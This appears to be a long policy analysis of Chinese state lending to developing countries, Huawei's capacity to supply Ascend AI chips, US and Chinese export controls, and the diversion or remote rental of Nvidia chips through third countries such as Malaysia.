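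Many of these terms are normal in commercial lending. Every commercial contract that Gelpern and colleagues used for comparison has a cross-default clause, and a standard template for bank loans also covers changes in law. The researchers found no clause protecting other entities from the lender's country in the 142 comparison contracts, but all of those contracts were with Cameroon. Chinese state lenders differ from private banks mainly because their owner, the Chinese state, can change the policies that trigger the clauses.

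Argentina is the clearest case of a lender using one of these terms. China Development Bank had lent $2 billion for a railway, and its contract allowed it to cancel the loan if Argentina cancelled a separate $4.7 billion loan for two dams. When a new government tried to stop the dams on environmental grounds, the bank threatened to cancel the railway loan, and the government soon backed down. There is no well-documented case of a Chinese lender doing this over a technology purchase, but that is weak evidence that it never happens, because every contract in the sample signed after 2014 requires some confidentiality from the borrower, and a private warning would leave even less trace.

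The revised version of *How China Lends* (Gelpern, Horn and colleagues, 2022) reported the same main results as the original. *How China Collateralizes* (Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues, 2025) found that almost half of Chinese lending to public borrowers in developing countries, some $420 billion, was secured by collateral. The lenders usually prefer cash in a bank account, often in China, to a claim on a port or power station. More than 60% of the secured loans draw on income from exports, such as oil or copper, that are unrelated to the project, according to Stanford SCCEI's *How China Collateralizes*.

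Kenya also signed an agreement in 2017 for an escrow account, managed by a third party, to support the two earlier Huawei loans. Such an account makes a lender's threats more credible because the lender may be able to collect its money without going to court. Demanding immediate repayment would still be an extreme response to a purchase of servers. If a Chinese bank demanded $185 million at once because Kenya had spent $50 million on Nvidia chips, it could push Kenya towards default and lose money itself. Even without a contract clause, the bank could more easily refuse the next loan or take longer to agree to debt relief.

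### Less new credit for poorer countries

AidData counts $2.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, but the share going to low-income and lower-middle-income countries, such as Kenya, fell from 88% in 2000 to 24% in 2023. Infrastructure projects once made up 75% of the lending and now make up less than a quarter. China lent about $140 billion in 2023 (Wooley 2025, *China's massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course*), so the poorer countries' share would have been around $34 billion.

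Many borrowers now pay China more than they receive from it in new loans. The Lowy Institute's *Peak repayment* (2025) estimated that developing countries would pay Chinese lenders $35 billion in 2025, including $22 billion from 75 of the poorest and most vulnerable. New loan commitments had settled at about $7 billion a year. China took in more than it lent in 18 developing countries in 2012, and in 60 by 2023.

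The $7 billion and $140 billion estimates differ so much partly because the Lowy Institute uses debts that governments report to the World Bank, while AidData also includes loans to private companies and rich countries. For a ministry that wants a loan like Konza's, the Lowy figure is the better guide, although it misses some loans to state companies.

China's remaining lending is concentrated in its neighbours, including Pakistan and Mongolia, and in exporters of important minerals, such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. Exports of advanced AI chips to all three need a US licence. A Chinese supplier there may be able to offer cheap credit while its American competitor waits for a BIS licence, and both the credit and the delay would favour Huawei. Exports to Angola and Kenya need no licence, but those countries may find it harder than before to get a new Chinese loan.

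Another widely used count covers construction contracts and investments, but not loans. *China Belt and Road Initiative (BRI) Investment Report 2026 H1* (Nedopil, 2026) recorded $126.4 billion of deals in the first half of 2026 across the 150 countries that have joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. This total, a record for a first half-year, included $76.5 billion in construction contracts and $49.8 billion in investments. The investments include plans that companies have only announced. China's commerce ministry recorded just $14.7 billion of non-financial investment in these countries from January to May, down 5.7%.

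Nedopil's technology category grew by about 11% to $17 billion, but it is of little use for estimating Chinese spending on data centres and AI hardware because it covers mostly industrial plants. Batteries and green ammonia (made with renewable electricity) led the growth. Notable deals include a $2.6 billion battery factory in Indonesia and a $2.4 billion battery park in Portugal.

According to the report, Chinese policy banks used to finance many construction contracts for Chinese builders, often with a guarantee from the local government. Recently, many projects have instead used groups of lenders that include international partners. In Egypt, for instance, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development is lending up to $223.5 million for battery storage that Chinese contractors are building. An international lender usually has its own purchasing rules and no reason to insist on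 Chinese equipment.

### Whether dependence changes governments' decisions

Countries that borrow heavily from China seem to buy more Chinese technology, but this doesn't show that the loans caused the purchases. China may prefer to lend to governments that would have bought from Huawei anyway.

Suppose ten governments are friendly to China and each has an 80% chance of choosing Huawei, while ten others are wary of China and each has a 20% chance. Loans don't change these chances. If China lends to eight of the friendly governments and two of the wary ones, about 68% of borrowers will choose Huawei, compared with 32% of the others. A researcher who compared the two groups might wrongly attribute the gap of 36 percentage points to the loans.

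Studies of voting at the United Nations face the same problem. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Axel Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and three co-authors, 2018) used statistical models to explain how much Chinese finance each African country received, with its voting record in the UN General Assembly as one of the factors. On average, a government that voted with China an extra 10% of the time received 86% more aid, while China's less generous loans depended more on economic interests. The association between votes and aid is large, but the models used votes to explain aid, not the other way round. The result is equally consistent with governments changing their votes to earn aid and with China rewarding governments that had always agreed with it.

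The Lowy Institute reports that new Chinese loans followed within 18 months after Honduras, Nicaragua, the Solomon Islands, Burkina Faso and the Dominican Republic switched recognition from Taiwan to China. These governments made their decisions before the loans were announced, but the expectation of money may well have influenced them. Existing debt to China probably did not, since several of the loans were the first of their size. A government could similarly promise to buy Huawei equipment to get a loan. If so, the prospect of new credit would affect its choice of hardware more than existing debt does.

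Researchers can reduce this problem by looking for changes in Chinese lending that are unrelated to the borrower. In a separate study of economic growth, Dreher and his co-authors used the fact that China finances more projects abroad when its factories produce more steel, and that the increase is larger for regular borrowers than for occasional ones. Researchers could use a similar method to test whether regular borrowers bought more from Huawei after China had a surplus to lend. The method assumes that the surplus affects purchases only through lending, which is doubtful here because Huawei might also cut its prices when the Chinese economy is weak.

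Decisions about Huawei's 5G equipment are hard to interpret. Most of the countries that have banned it, such as Australia, Britain, Canada and Sweden, are rich and have close military ties with the United States, while most heavy borrowers from China are poorer and have weaker ties. A simple comparison therefore can't separate the effect of debt from the effects of income and alliances. Many poor countries also never made a formal decision. Their mobile operators, often private companies, bought Huawei equipment because it was good and cheap, and counting these purchases as government choices would exaggerate Beijing's influence.

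The total amount of Chinese credit a country receives is a poor predictor of whether it will choose Chinese hardware. The United States is the largest recipient, and Britain received $60 billion between 2000 and 2023 by AidData's count, yet both excluded Huawei from their 5G networks. The loans went largely to companies and were small compared with either economy, so these two cases don't show how Laos would behave.

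Costa Rica is a closer comparison, since it is a middle-income country whose government has borrowed from China. In 2023 it decided to accept 5G suppliers only from countries that had joined an international convention on cybercrime, which excluded Huawei because China has not joined. Its debt to China was modest, so it had less to fear than Laos or Djibouti would. Kenya owes China a larger share of its debt, yet it has dealt with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. Both countries show that a borrower from China can turn to other suppliers, though neither proves that debt has no effect.

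The US government seems to take the connection seriously, since it offered to refinance Ecuador's Chinese debts only if Ecuador excluded Chinese telecom companies. If those debts carried a clause like the one in the 2010 contract, repaying them early would also have removed the risk that excluding the companies counted as a default.

### From telecom networks to AI chips

Chinese finance would probably affect purchases of AI chips less than it affected purchases of telecom equipment. Huawei was a leading maker of 5G equipment and could supply it in large quantities. Its main Western competitors, Ericsson and Nokia, were European, and the United States had no comparable manufacturer to promote. American companies make the strongest AI chips, and Huawei has fewer chips to sell.

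Computing equipment from different suppliers is also easier to combine than telecom equipment. An operator with Huawei 4G antennas could save money by choosing Huawei again for 5G, because the old and new parts of a network have to work together. A ministry can add Nvidia servers to a site with Huawei storage without replacing the storage. It will need engineers who know Nvidia's software, but they are easier to find than engineers who know Huawei's.

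The telecom evidence is more useful when a government buys a whole system in one contract. Huawei offered African countries a network, training and Chinese credit together, and it could offer a data centre in the same way, with AI chips, cloud software and a Chinese model already installed. A ministry that has few engineers and cannot make a large payment might prefer this to a faster chip that it had to finance and set up itself.

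Washington could do little to stop a country from buying Huawei's antennas except warn it, offer money or threaten to share less intelligence. With AI chips, it can also block access to the better American product, but a government that fears losing that access may prefer a supplier whose sales Washington can't block. A loan from China Eximbank could pay for Huawei's AI chips, if Huawei has enough to deliver.

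## What Chinese suppliers can deliver

If the United States refused a country American AI chips, Huawei could probably sell it a few thousand of its own Ascend chips. But Huawei would have to divert most of its best chips from customers in China to fill a large AI data centre. Even small sales have proved difficult. Huawei has offered Ascend chips to foreign buyers since 2025, but by early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed a completed export.

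### What limits Huawei's output

Huawei designs its AI chips and relies increasingly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make them. US and allied export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. A Huawei chip of the same size therefore has about half as many transistors.

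SMIC also has to expose some layers several times, which slows production and makes errors more likely. Each Ascend chip contains two large pieces of silicon, called dies. If defects land at random, the share of dies that work falls steeply as they get bigger:

share that work = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, about 18% of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, would work. About 35% of the 400-square-millimetre dies in the newer Ascend 950 would work, and more of them would fit on each silicon wafer. Huawei probably shrank the die for this reason, giving up some speed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's study for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that the 950 has a lower total processing performance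 (TPP) than the 910C.

The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably limits Huawei's production of Ascend chips more than the supply of dies does. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the dies and feed them data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, enough for tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else. The US restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by then, but Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. Chinese memory makers are only starting to replace them. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

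According to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026), Huawei acknowledged in September that it could not keep up with demand. *Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December the company asked prospective customers for a coming chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A foreign ministry could hardly do that, because it would have to send restricted memory to China for the factory to mount beside the dies before the chip is finished.

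### Production and demand in 2026

Estimates of Huawei's output for 2026 run from about 600,000 chips to 2 million. The lowest comes from a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its 910C chips. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* adds that the plan allowed for up to 1.6 million dies across all models, enough for at most 800,000 two-die chips. Counting those dies as chips would double the total. McGuire used 1 million chips as a middle estimate and 2 million as a deliberately high one.

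Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million, based on how much memory Huawei could obtain for each model. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory, while the 950DT and the 910C need high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
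| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.8 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1.5 million** | | **880,000** |

Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100-equivalents on the same measure, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power. Any disagreement about the number of chips is small compared with this gap, and McGuire also arrives at about 4%, even with 2 million chips.

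The 950DT figures are the least certain. If Downing is right about Chinese HBM, the figure of 240,000 may be too high. Huawei's chip revenue does little to narrow the range. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) forecasts that Huawei will earn about $12 billion from chips this year, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. That revenue could come from 1.5 million chips at an average of $8,000 or 600,000 at $20,000.

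Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that the price of Huawei's 950PR chip rose by about 20% after the Chinese developer DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips. By June, Huawei and other Chinese makers had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Star's *Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese chips to reach that share, and says a chipmaker's main advantage until then will be its access to factories and components.

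American export approvals give a rough idea of the unmet demand. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If those chips were all as fast as Nvidia's H200, Chinese companies sought as much computing power from American suppliers in six months as Huawei makes in a year. Approval does not mean the chips were delivered, and Nvidia's sales in China had stalled by June.

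Even so, Huawei could supply a small country. The invented country with ten megawatts to spare would need about 8,000 950DT chips to get the 4,000 H100-equivalents it wanted, or 2.5% of the 320,000 that Huawei may make this year. Huawei would have to disappoint some Chinese customers, but the Chinese government might think a foreign sale was worth it.

A large site would be much harder for Huawei to supply. At the power use assumed for Kenya, a 100-megawatt site could run about 41,000 Nvidia B300 chips. To match their combined 4-bit computing speed, Huawei would have to supply about 275,000 of its 950DT chips, or 86% of the year's estimated output.

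### An Ascend chip compared with an Nvidia chip

The 950DT is the best current Ascend chip to compare with the B300 because both have fast memory. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026. Its price in the table is Epoch AI's assumption.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2026 | 2025 | 2022 |
| Speed on 4-bit numbers, in trillions of operations a second | 2,000 | 13,500 | Not supported |
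| Speed on 8-bit numbers | 1,000 | About 4,500 | 1,979 |
| Memory, in gigabytes | 144 | 288 | 80 |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 | 3.35 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 | |

The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, a chip four years older, but its memory is slightly faster. Epoch AI says early 950DTs may come with only 96 gigabytes of memory.

Suppose a government orders 2,000 of the 950DT, about the number of chips that Huawei offered Egypt in August 2026.

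| Basis for comparison | Calculation | Nvidia equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 2,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,979 | 1,011 H100s |
| 4-bit speed | 2,000 × 2,000 ÷ 13,500 | 296 B300s |
| Memory bandwidth | 2,000 × 4 ÷ 8 | 1,000 B300s |

For work limited by arithmetic, such as training a model or reading long documents, the Huawei order is equivalent to about 300 B300s, which fit in 37 servers. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) also puts Huawei's offer at a few hundred top Nvidia chips. If the buyer mainly wants a model to write answers, the order is equivalent to closer to 1,000 B300s, because the chip has to keep rereading the model from memory. At the prices in the table, the Huawei order costs $40 million. The equivalent Nvidia chips would cost $12 million if arithmetic is the limit and $40 million if memory is.

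Both comparisons probably overstate Huawei's performance, because its programming platform, CANN, gets less work out of each chip than Nvidia's CUDA. According to McGuire, DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C did about 60% as much work as an H100, although its rated speed is about 80% of the H100's. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek also tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers and went back to Nvidia.

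Running a finished model is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that companies in China now run strong open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips. A ministry that only wants to run a Chinese model in a standard configuration could leave most of the software to Huawei. A university whose students write their own programs would have a harder time. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

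Ascend chips also use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. Reliable power figures for the 950DT are scarce, but those for the 910C give some idea. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 of these chips, draws roughly 560 kilowatts and performs 300,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's GB200 rack draws about 145 kilowatts and performs 180,000 trillion, so Huawei's system uses about 2.3 times as much energy per operation.

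An order of 2,000 910C chips would draw 2.9 megawatts, while GB200s would need about 1.3 megawatts to do the same amount of computation. Including cooling, the extra electricity would cost about $3.2 million a year at the Kenyan price used earlier. China can offset the inefficiency with abundant electricity, but a borrower with one megawatt to spare would have to accept a smaller data centre.

### Attempts to sell Ascend chips abroad

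Malaysia briefly seemed to be the first foreign customer for Huawei's Ascend chips. On 19 May 2025 its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 units of Ascend hardware by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks about Huawei a day later and gave no reason. Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia, and the trade ministry described the project as a private venture.

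Later in 2025 Huawei approached buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It offered at most a couple of thousand chips, and only its second-best model, because it was making too few of the 910C. Stan reports that no sale followed. The Gulf buyers had no general objection to Chinese technology. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) describes dozens of agreements between Chinese technology companies and Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, but the largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture, and much of the work was in surveillance and smart cities.

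Huawei's offers in 2026 were more ambitious. The company included its newer 950 chips in the Egyptian bid, and the head of its cloud business in Latin America was considering selling them there. In September, Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report, said that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the government more control over national data. Malaysia was considering the 910C chip. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reported that nothing had been signed and that the number of chips was unclear.

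In late October the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, then telephoned Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim to ask for a role for American companies, and Malaysia is now preparing one American and one Chinese system, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026). The US offered $50 million towards the American system, according to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg report. IBM would lead the American group, which includes Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Officials still have to decide which government data each system will hold.

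Huawei may get its first government customer in Malaysia, though it will share the project with Nvidia. But Malaysia is not typical of countries that depend on Chinese finance, because it is much richer than Laos or Zambia and already has a large data-centre industry that American companies want to keep.

### The American warning about Ascend chips

A government that buys from Huawei to avoid a US licence may still break US law. On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon softened this to a warning that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models, "risks violating U.S. export controls", according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Possible penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges.

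Ascend chips probably depend on American design software or machines, which would bring them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) through the foreign direct product rule. Huawei is on the Entity List, so the chips' manufacturer needed a licence to supply it, and BIS presumes that the manufacturer had none. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item knowing that its supply broke the rules. A ministry that bought the chips, or a bank that lent it the money, could therefore violate the EAR without dealing with any American company.

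The change of wording matters because the argument depends on facts about each chip and on what the buyer knew. BIS's guidance named the 910B, 910C and 910D. The 950 did not yet exist, but the same reasoning would probably apply to it, because SMIC still uses American machines and the chip's TPP is well over the threshold of 4,800. It performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000.

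BIS does not appear to have penalised anybody for using an Ascend chip abroad. Stan says that no government has tested the BIS warning by openly defying it. Malaysia came close, and the United States reportedly responded with a telephone call and an offer of money. Enforcing the warning against another government's ministry would be awkward, but the ministry's contractors and banks may have American business to lose. Complying with the warning also carries a risk. China's commerce ministry said in May 2025 that anyone who helped to enforce the American measure could be breaking Chinese law, so a bank in Nairobi that refused to finance Ascend chips because of the warning could in theory face legal trouble in China.

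### Chinese clouds and open models

A country can also rent computing power from a Chinese cloud company. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have cloud regions outside China, and Huawei's include Johannesburg and Cairo. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed cloud regions in 2023, they looked only for Nvidia chips, so any AI chips they found in a Chinese company's foreign region were American. Under the headquarters test, Chinese cloud companies now need a US licence to buy more fast American AI chips.

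The companies disclose little about which chips each foreign region uses. They could keep their old Nvidia chips, buy slower ones that need no licence, rent from other operators or bring Ascend chips from China. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. Chinese cloud regions abroad therefore look like a poor substitute for a refused order of several thousand chips.

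Huawei can also give foreign customers remote access to Ascend chips in China, and Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company was offering access to a CloudMatrix system this way. Customers' data would then leave their own country, which would defeat the purpose of a project like Malaysia's.

Software may be the more useful Chinese substitute. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's V4, is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines. V4 has up to a trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, according to Tom's Hardware. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter used, so V4 needs about 74 billion operations per token. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier would need about 800 billion if it used every parameter for each token.

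V4 still needs enough memory for all its parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the model would just fit in a server with eight 950DTs (1,152 gigabytes) but not in one with eight H100s (640 gigabytes).

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines whether US controls encouraged this kind of work. Around major US policy events, developers made more copies of Chinese language-model projects for their own use, with an average increase of 0.143 copies a week per project, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. These findings are consistent with scarcity pushing Chinese developers towards open and efficient models, but other events in the same years, including the release of several popular models, may also have contributed.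 The study compares China with the United States, so it can't show how widely poorer countries use this work.

Its finding about small models is more directly useful to them. Outside developers who trained the models further for particular tasks repeatedly matched or beat the official versions, and small models gained the most. A ministry could run a small model on a few older Nvidia chips that need no licence. Chinese software helps a country do without restricted chips, but it does not require Chinese hardware and may make an Nvidia server more useful.

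### China's draft export controls

Countries that turned to Chinese suppliers to avoid US licensing might soon need a licence from China. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

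China's technology controls usually apply more to know-how, such as designs, methods and software, than to finished goods. Under that approach, Huawei could sell 2,000 boxed chips without a technology licence, but it might need one to transfer the methods for connecting and running them as a single system. Ascend buyers depend heavily on those methods, because Huawei makes up for slow chips by joining many together. The final wording could be narrower, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

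The difference between installing a model locally and accessing it remotely matters to governments that want to keep their data in the country. Kenya could use a restricted Chinese model over the internet without the Chinese government's permission, but Huawei might need permission to install the same model at Konza. If China Eximbank were also financing the project, the Chinese government would control both the loan and the licence. An open-weight model that the ministry had already downloaded would carry less risk.

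### Would refusals hand markets to Huawei?

Critics of the controls argue that each refused licence gives Huawei a customer and helps it improve. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Huawei "the single most formidable technology company in China", according to China Money Network. Huang has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on his opinion. A foreign government that installs Ascend chips will train its engineers on Huawei's CANN software, and their experience will make the next Huawei order easier. Hugging Face also reports that Chinese chip production grew faster as American controls tightened. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the growth, since Beijing was already spending heavily on its chip industry before they began.

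McGuire answers that Huawei cannot take over markets it lacks the chips to supply. He argues that the controls on chipmaking machines and memory protect Nvidia's foreign sales by keeping Huawei's output low. The supply estimates support this for large data centres. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total computing output until 2030.

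The two arguments concern different controls. Refusing to sell Nvidia chips to a country creates demand for Huawei's, while restricting SMIC's access to machinery and Huawei's access to memory reduces the supply. Washington could keep the restrictions on machinery and approve every Nvidia sale to Laos. McGuire's case for controls therefore doesn't support refusing licences to poor countries. It also doesn't rule out small sales by Huawei, because 2,000 chips are a tiny part of its output and could be enough for a national AI project.

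If Tencent and Alibaba received the Nvidia chips that Washington has approved for sale to China, they would need fewer from Huawei, which could then export more. McGuire warns that such sales could help China build data centres around the world. Nvidia could then face more competition in Africa as a result of a policy meant to win back its Chinese customers.

The location of Huawei's first sales will help show whether the critics are right. Pakistan and Laos need US licences and Kenya and Angola do not, though all four borrow heavily from China. If Huawei sold mainly to Pakistan and Laos, especially after BIS had refused or delayed an order from an American supplier, the critics would have a strong case. Repeat orders would strengthen it, because a government might buy its first cluster only as a political gesture.

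McGuire's side would gain support if exports stayed in the low thousands, deliveries ran late and prices in China kept rising, while countries that had been refused by Washington rented chips elsewhere. A later surge in exports could also support it. If Huawei sold as readily in Kenya and Angola as in Pakistan and Laos once Chinese factories produced more HBM, the HBM shortage would explain the earlier lack of sales better than US licensing policy would.

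## Diversion and remote rental through third countries

Chinese companies want more American computing power than US export controls allow them to buy, and much of what they get comes through other countries. In diversion, a buyer in a permitted country orders Nvidia servers that end up in China. In remote rental, the servers stay in Malaysia or Indonesia and a Chinese company rents time on them over a network. Diversion was always illegal under US rules, but rental was generally legal until 19 November 2026, when BIS began to require licences for data centres with large Chinese customers.

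### Diverted, rented and bought abroad

In a typical diversion case, a trading or cloud company tells the supplier that it will use the servers itself, then resells them through brokers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the price of smuggled chips at up to twice what the manufacturer charges. Selling them is legal inside China, so sellers there operate fairly openly. A New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them.

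Chinese companies can rent chips in third countries without deceiving anyone. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives two examples from press reports. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. At 36,000 TPP per chip, INF Tech's chips total about seven times the new threshold of 12 million TPP, and Tencent's total 45 times the threshold.

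Some Chinese companies may have bought chips through their foreign subsidiaries. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that exporters were unsure for about a year whether the headquarters test still applied, and that a supply-chain source told Reuters hundreds of thousands of chips were sold in that time. That would be comparable to estimates of the number smuggled, but the figure comes from one anonymous source, and the purchases may have been legal.

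If the aim is to deny China computing power, a smuggled chip is worse than a rented one, because an operator can cut off a tenant but nobody can take back a smuggled chip. Tan adds that US intelligence agencies may be able to learn about Chinese developers from American cloud companies, and would lose that source if the developers left. But renting gives a Chinese developer thousands of new chips in one working cluster, maintained by the operator, which is much better for training than a few crates of chips from a broker.

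### Why trade hubs are exposed

Singapore and Malaysia earn part of their income by re-exporting imported electronics. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this equipment probably stayed in Malaysia, which was building data centres. But customs officers would have trouble identifying any AI servers that were shipped onward, because they look much like other servers.

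Malaysian rules also give officials little oversight of AI chips. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that importing the chips requires no licence and that data centres need not disclose their end users.

Chinese companies also have ordinary reasons to own businesses in these countries. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes Chinese cloud companies and server operators expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. A subsidiary with an office, staff and customers is a more convincing buyer than a shell company.

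Most countries that borrow heavily from China are less suitable for diversion. An order for 4,000 chips would stand out in Zambia or Djibouti, which import few advanced servers and have few buildings that could plausibly hold them. Smugglers could still move to such countries now that buyers in Malaysia and Singapore need licences and a front company in Djibouti or Angola does not. If they did, BIS would have a reason to add those countries to its list, and genuine local buyers would then need licences too.

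### Estimates of diverted chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. It combines two calculations. One multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by sales per dealer and gives about 700,000. The other starts from indictments and press investigations and gives about 530,000.

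A simplified version of the calculation from indictments and press reports shows where the uncertainty lies:

smuggled = alleged × share of allegations that hold up ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The smuggling allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI treats between half and all of the largest case as real. If three-quarters of it is real, along with half of the next largest, the sum falls to 190,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which reduces the figure to 150,000. If a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the smuggled total is 600,000. It is 190,000 if 80% is detected and 1.5 million if 10% is. Epoch AI's own range for this method is 180,000 to 1.6 million, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Researchers can't directly measure that rate for chips, and Epoch AI based its guess partly on tax evasion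 and corporate fraud.

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged computing power, and no court has ruled on either.

| Case | What investigators or journalists allege | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | $2.5 billion of servers, about 80,000 chips, sold to a front company | 141,000 | The company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 imported chips not found at its sites | 111,000 | Under investigation; the company denies wrongdoing |
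| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s shipped between October 2024 and January 2025 | 126 | Prosecutors described the shipments in court |

Fortune (2026) reports on the Supermicro charges and the case of the 400 A100s, in which law enforcement stopped two further attempts. The Supermicro indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025, though prosecutors allege that most of the front company's orders went there.

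Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company and a large customer of Nvidia. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips could have gone to China, but some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say that diversion had occurred. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the simplified total falls from 600,000 to about 430,000.

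Trade statistics provide a rough check on diversion. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the price assumed for Kenya, $500,000 per eight-chip server, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 51,000 chips. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could recording methods, because importing countries usually record where goods were made and exporting countries record where they are going next. A server assembled in Malaysia and sold through a Hong Kong dealer could therefore appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's. The gap may also include ordinary servers, which need no US licence.

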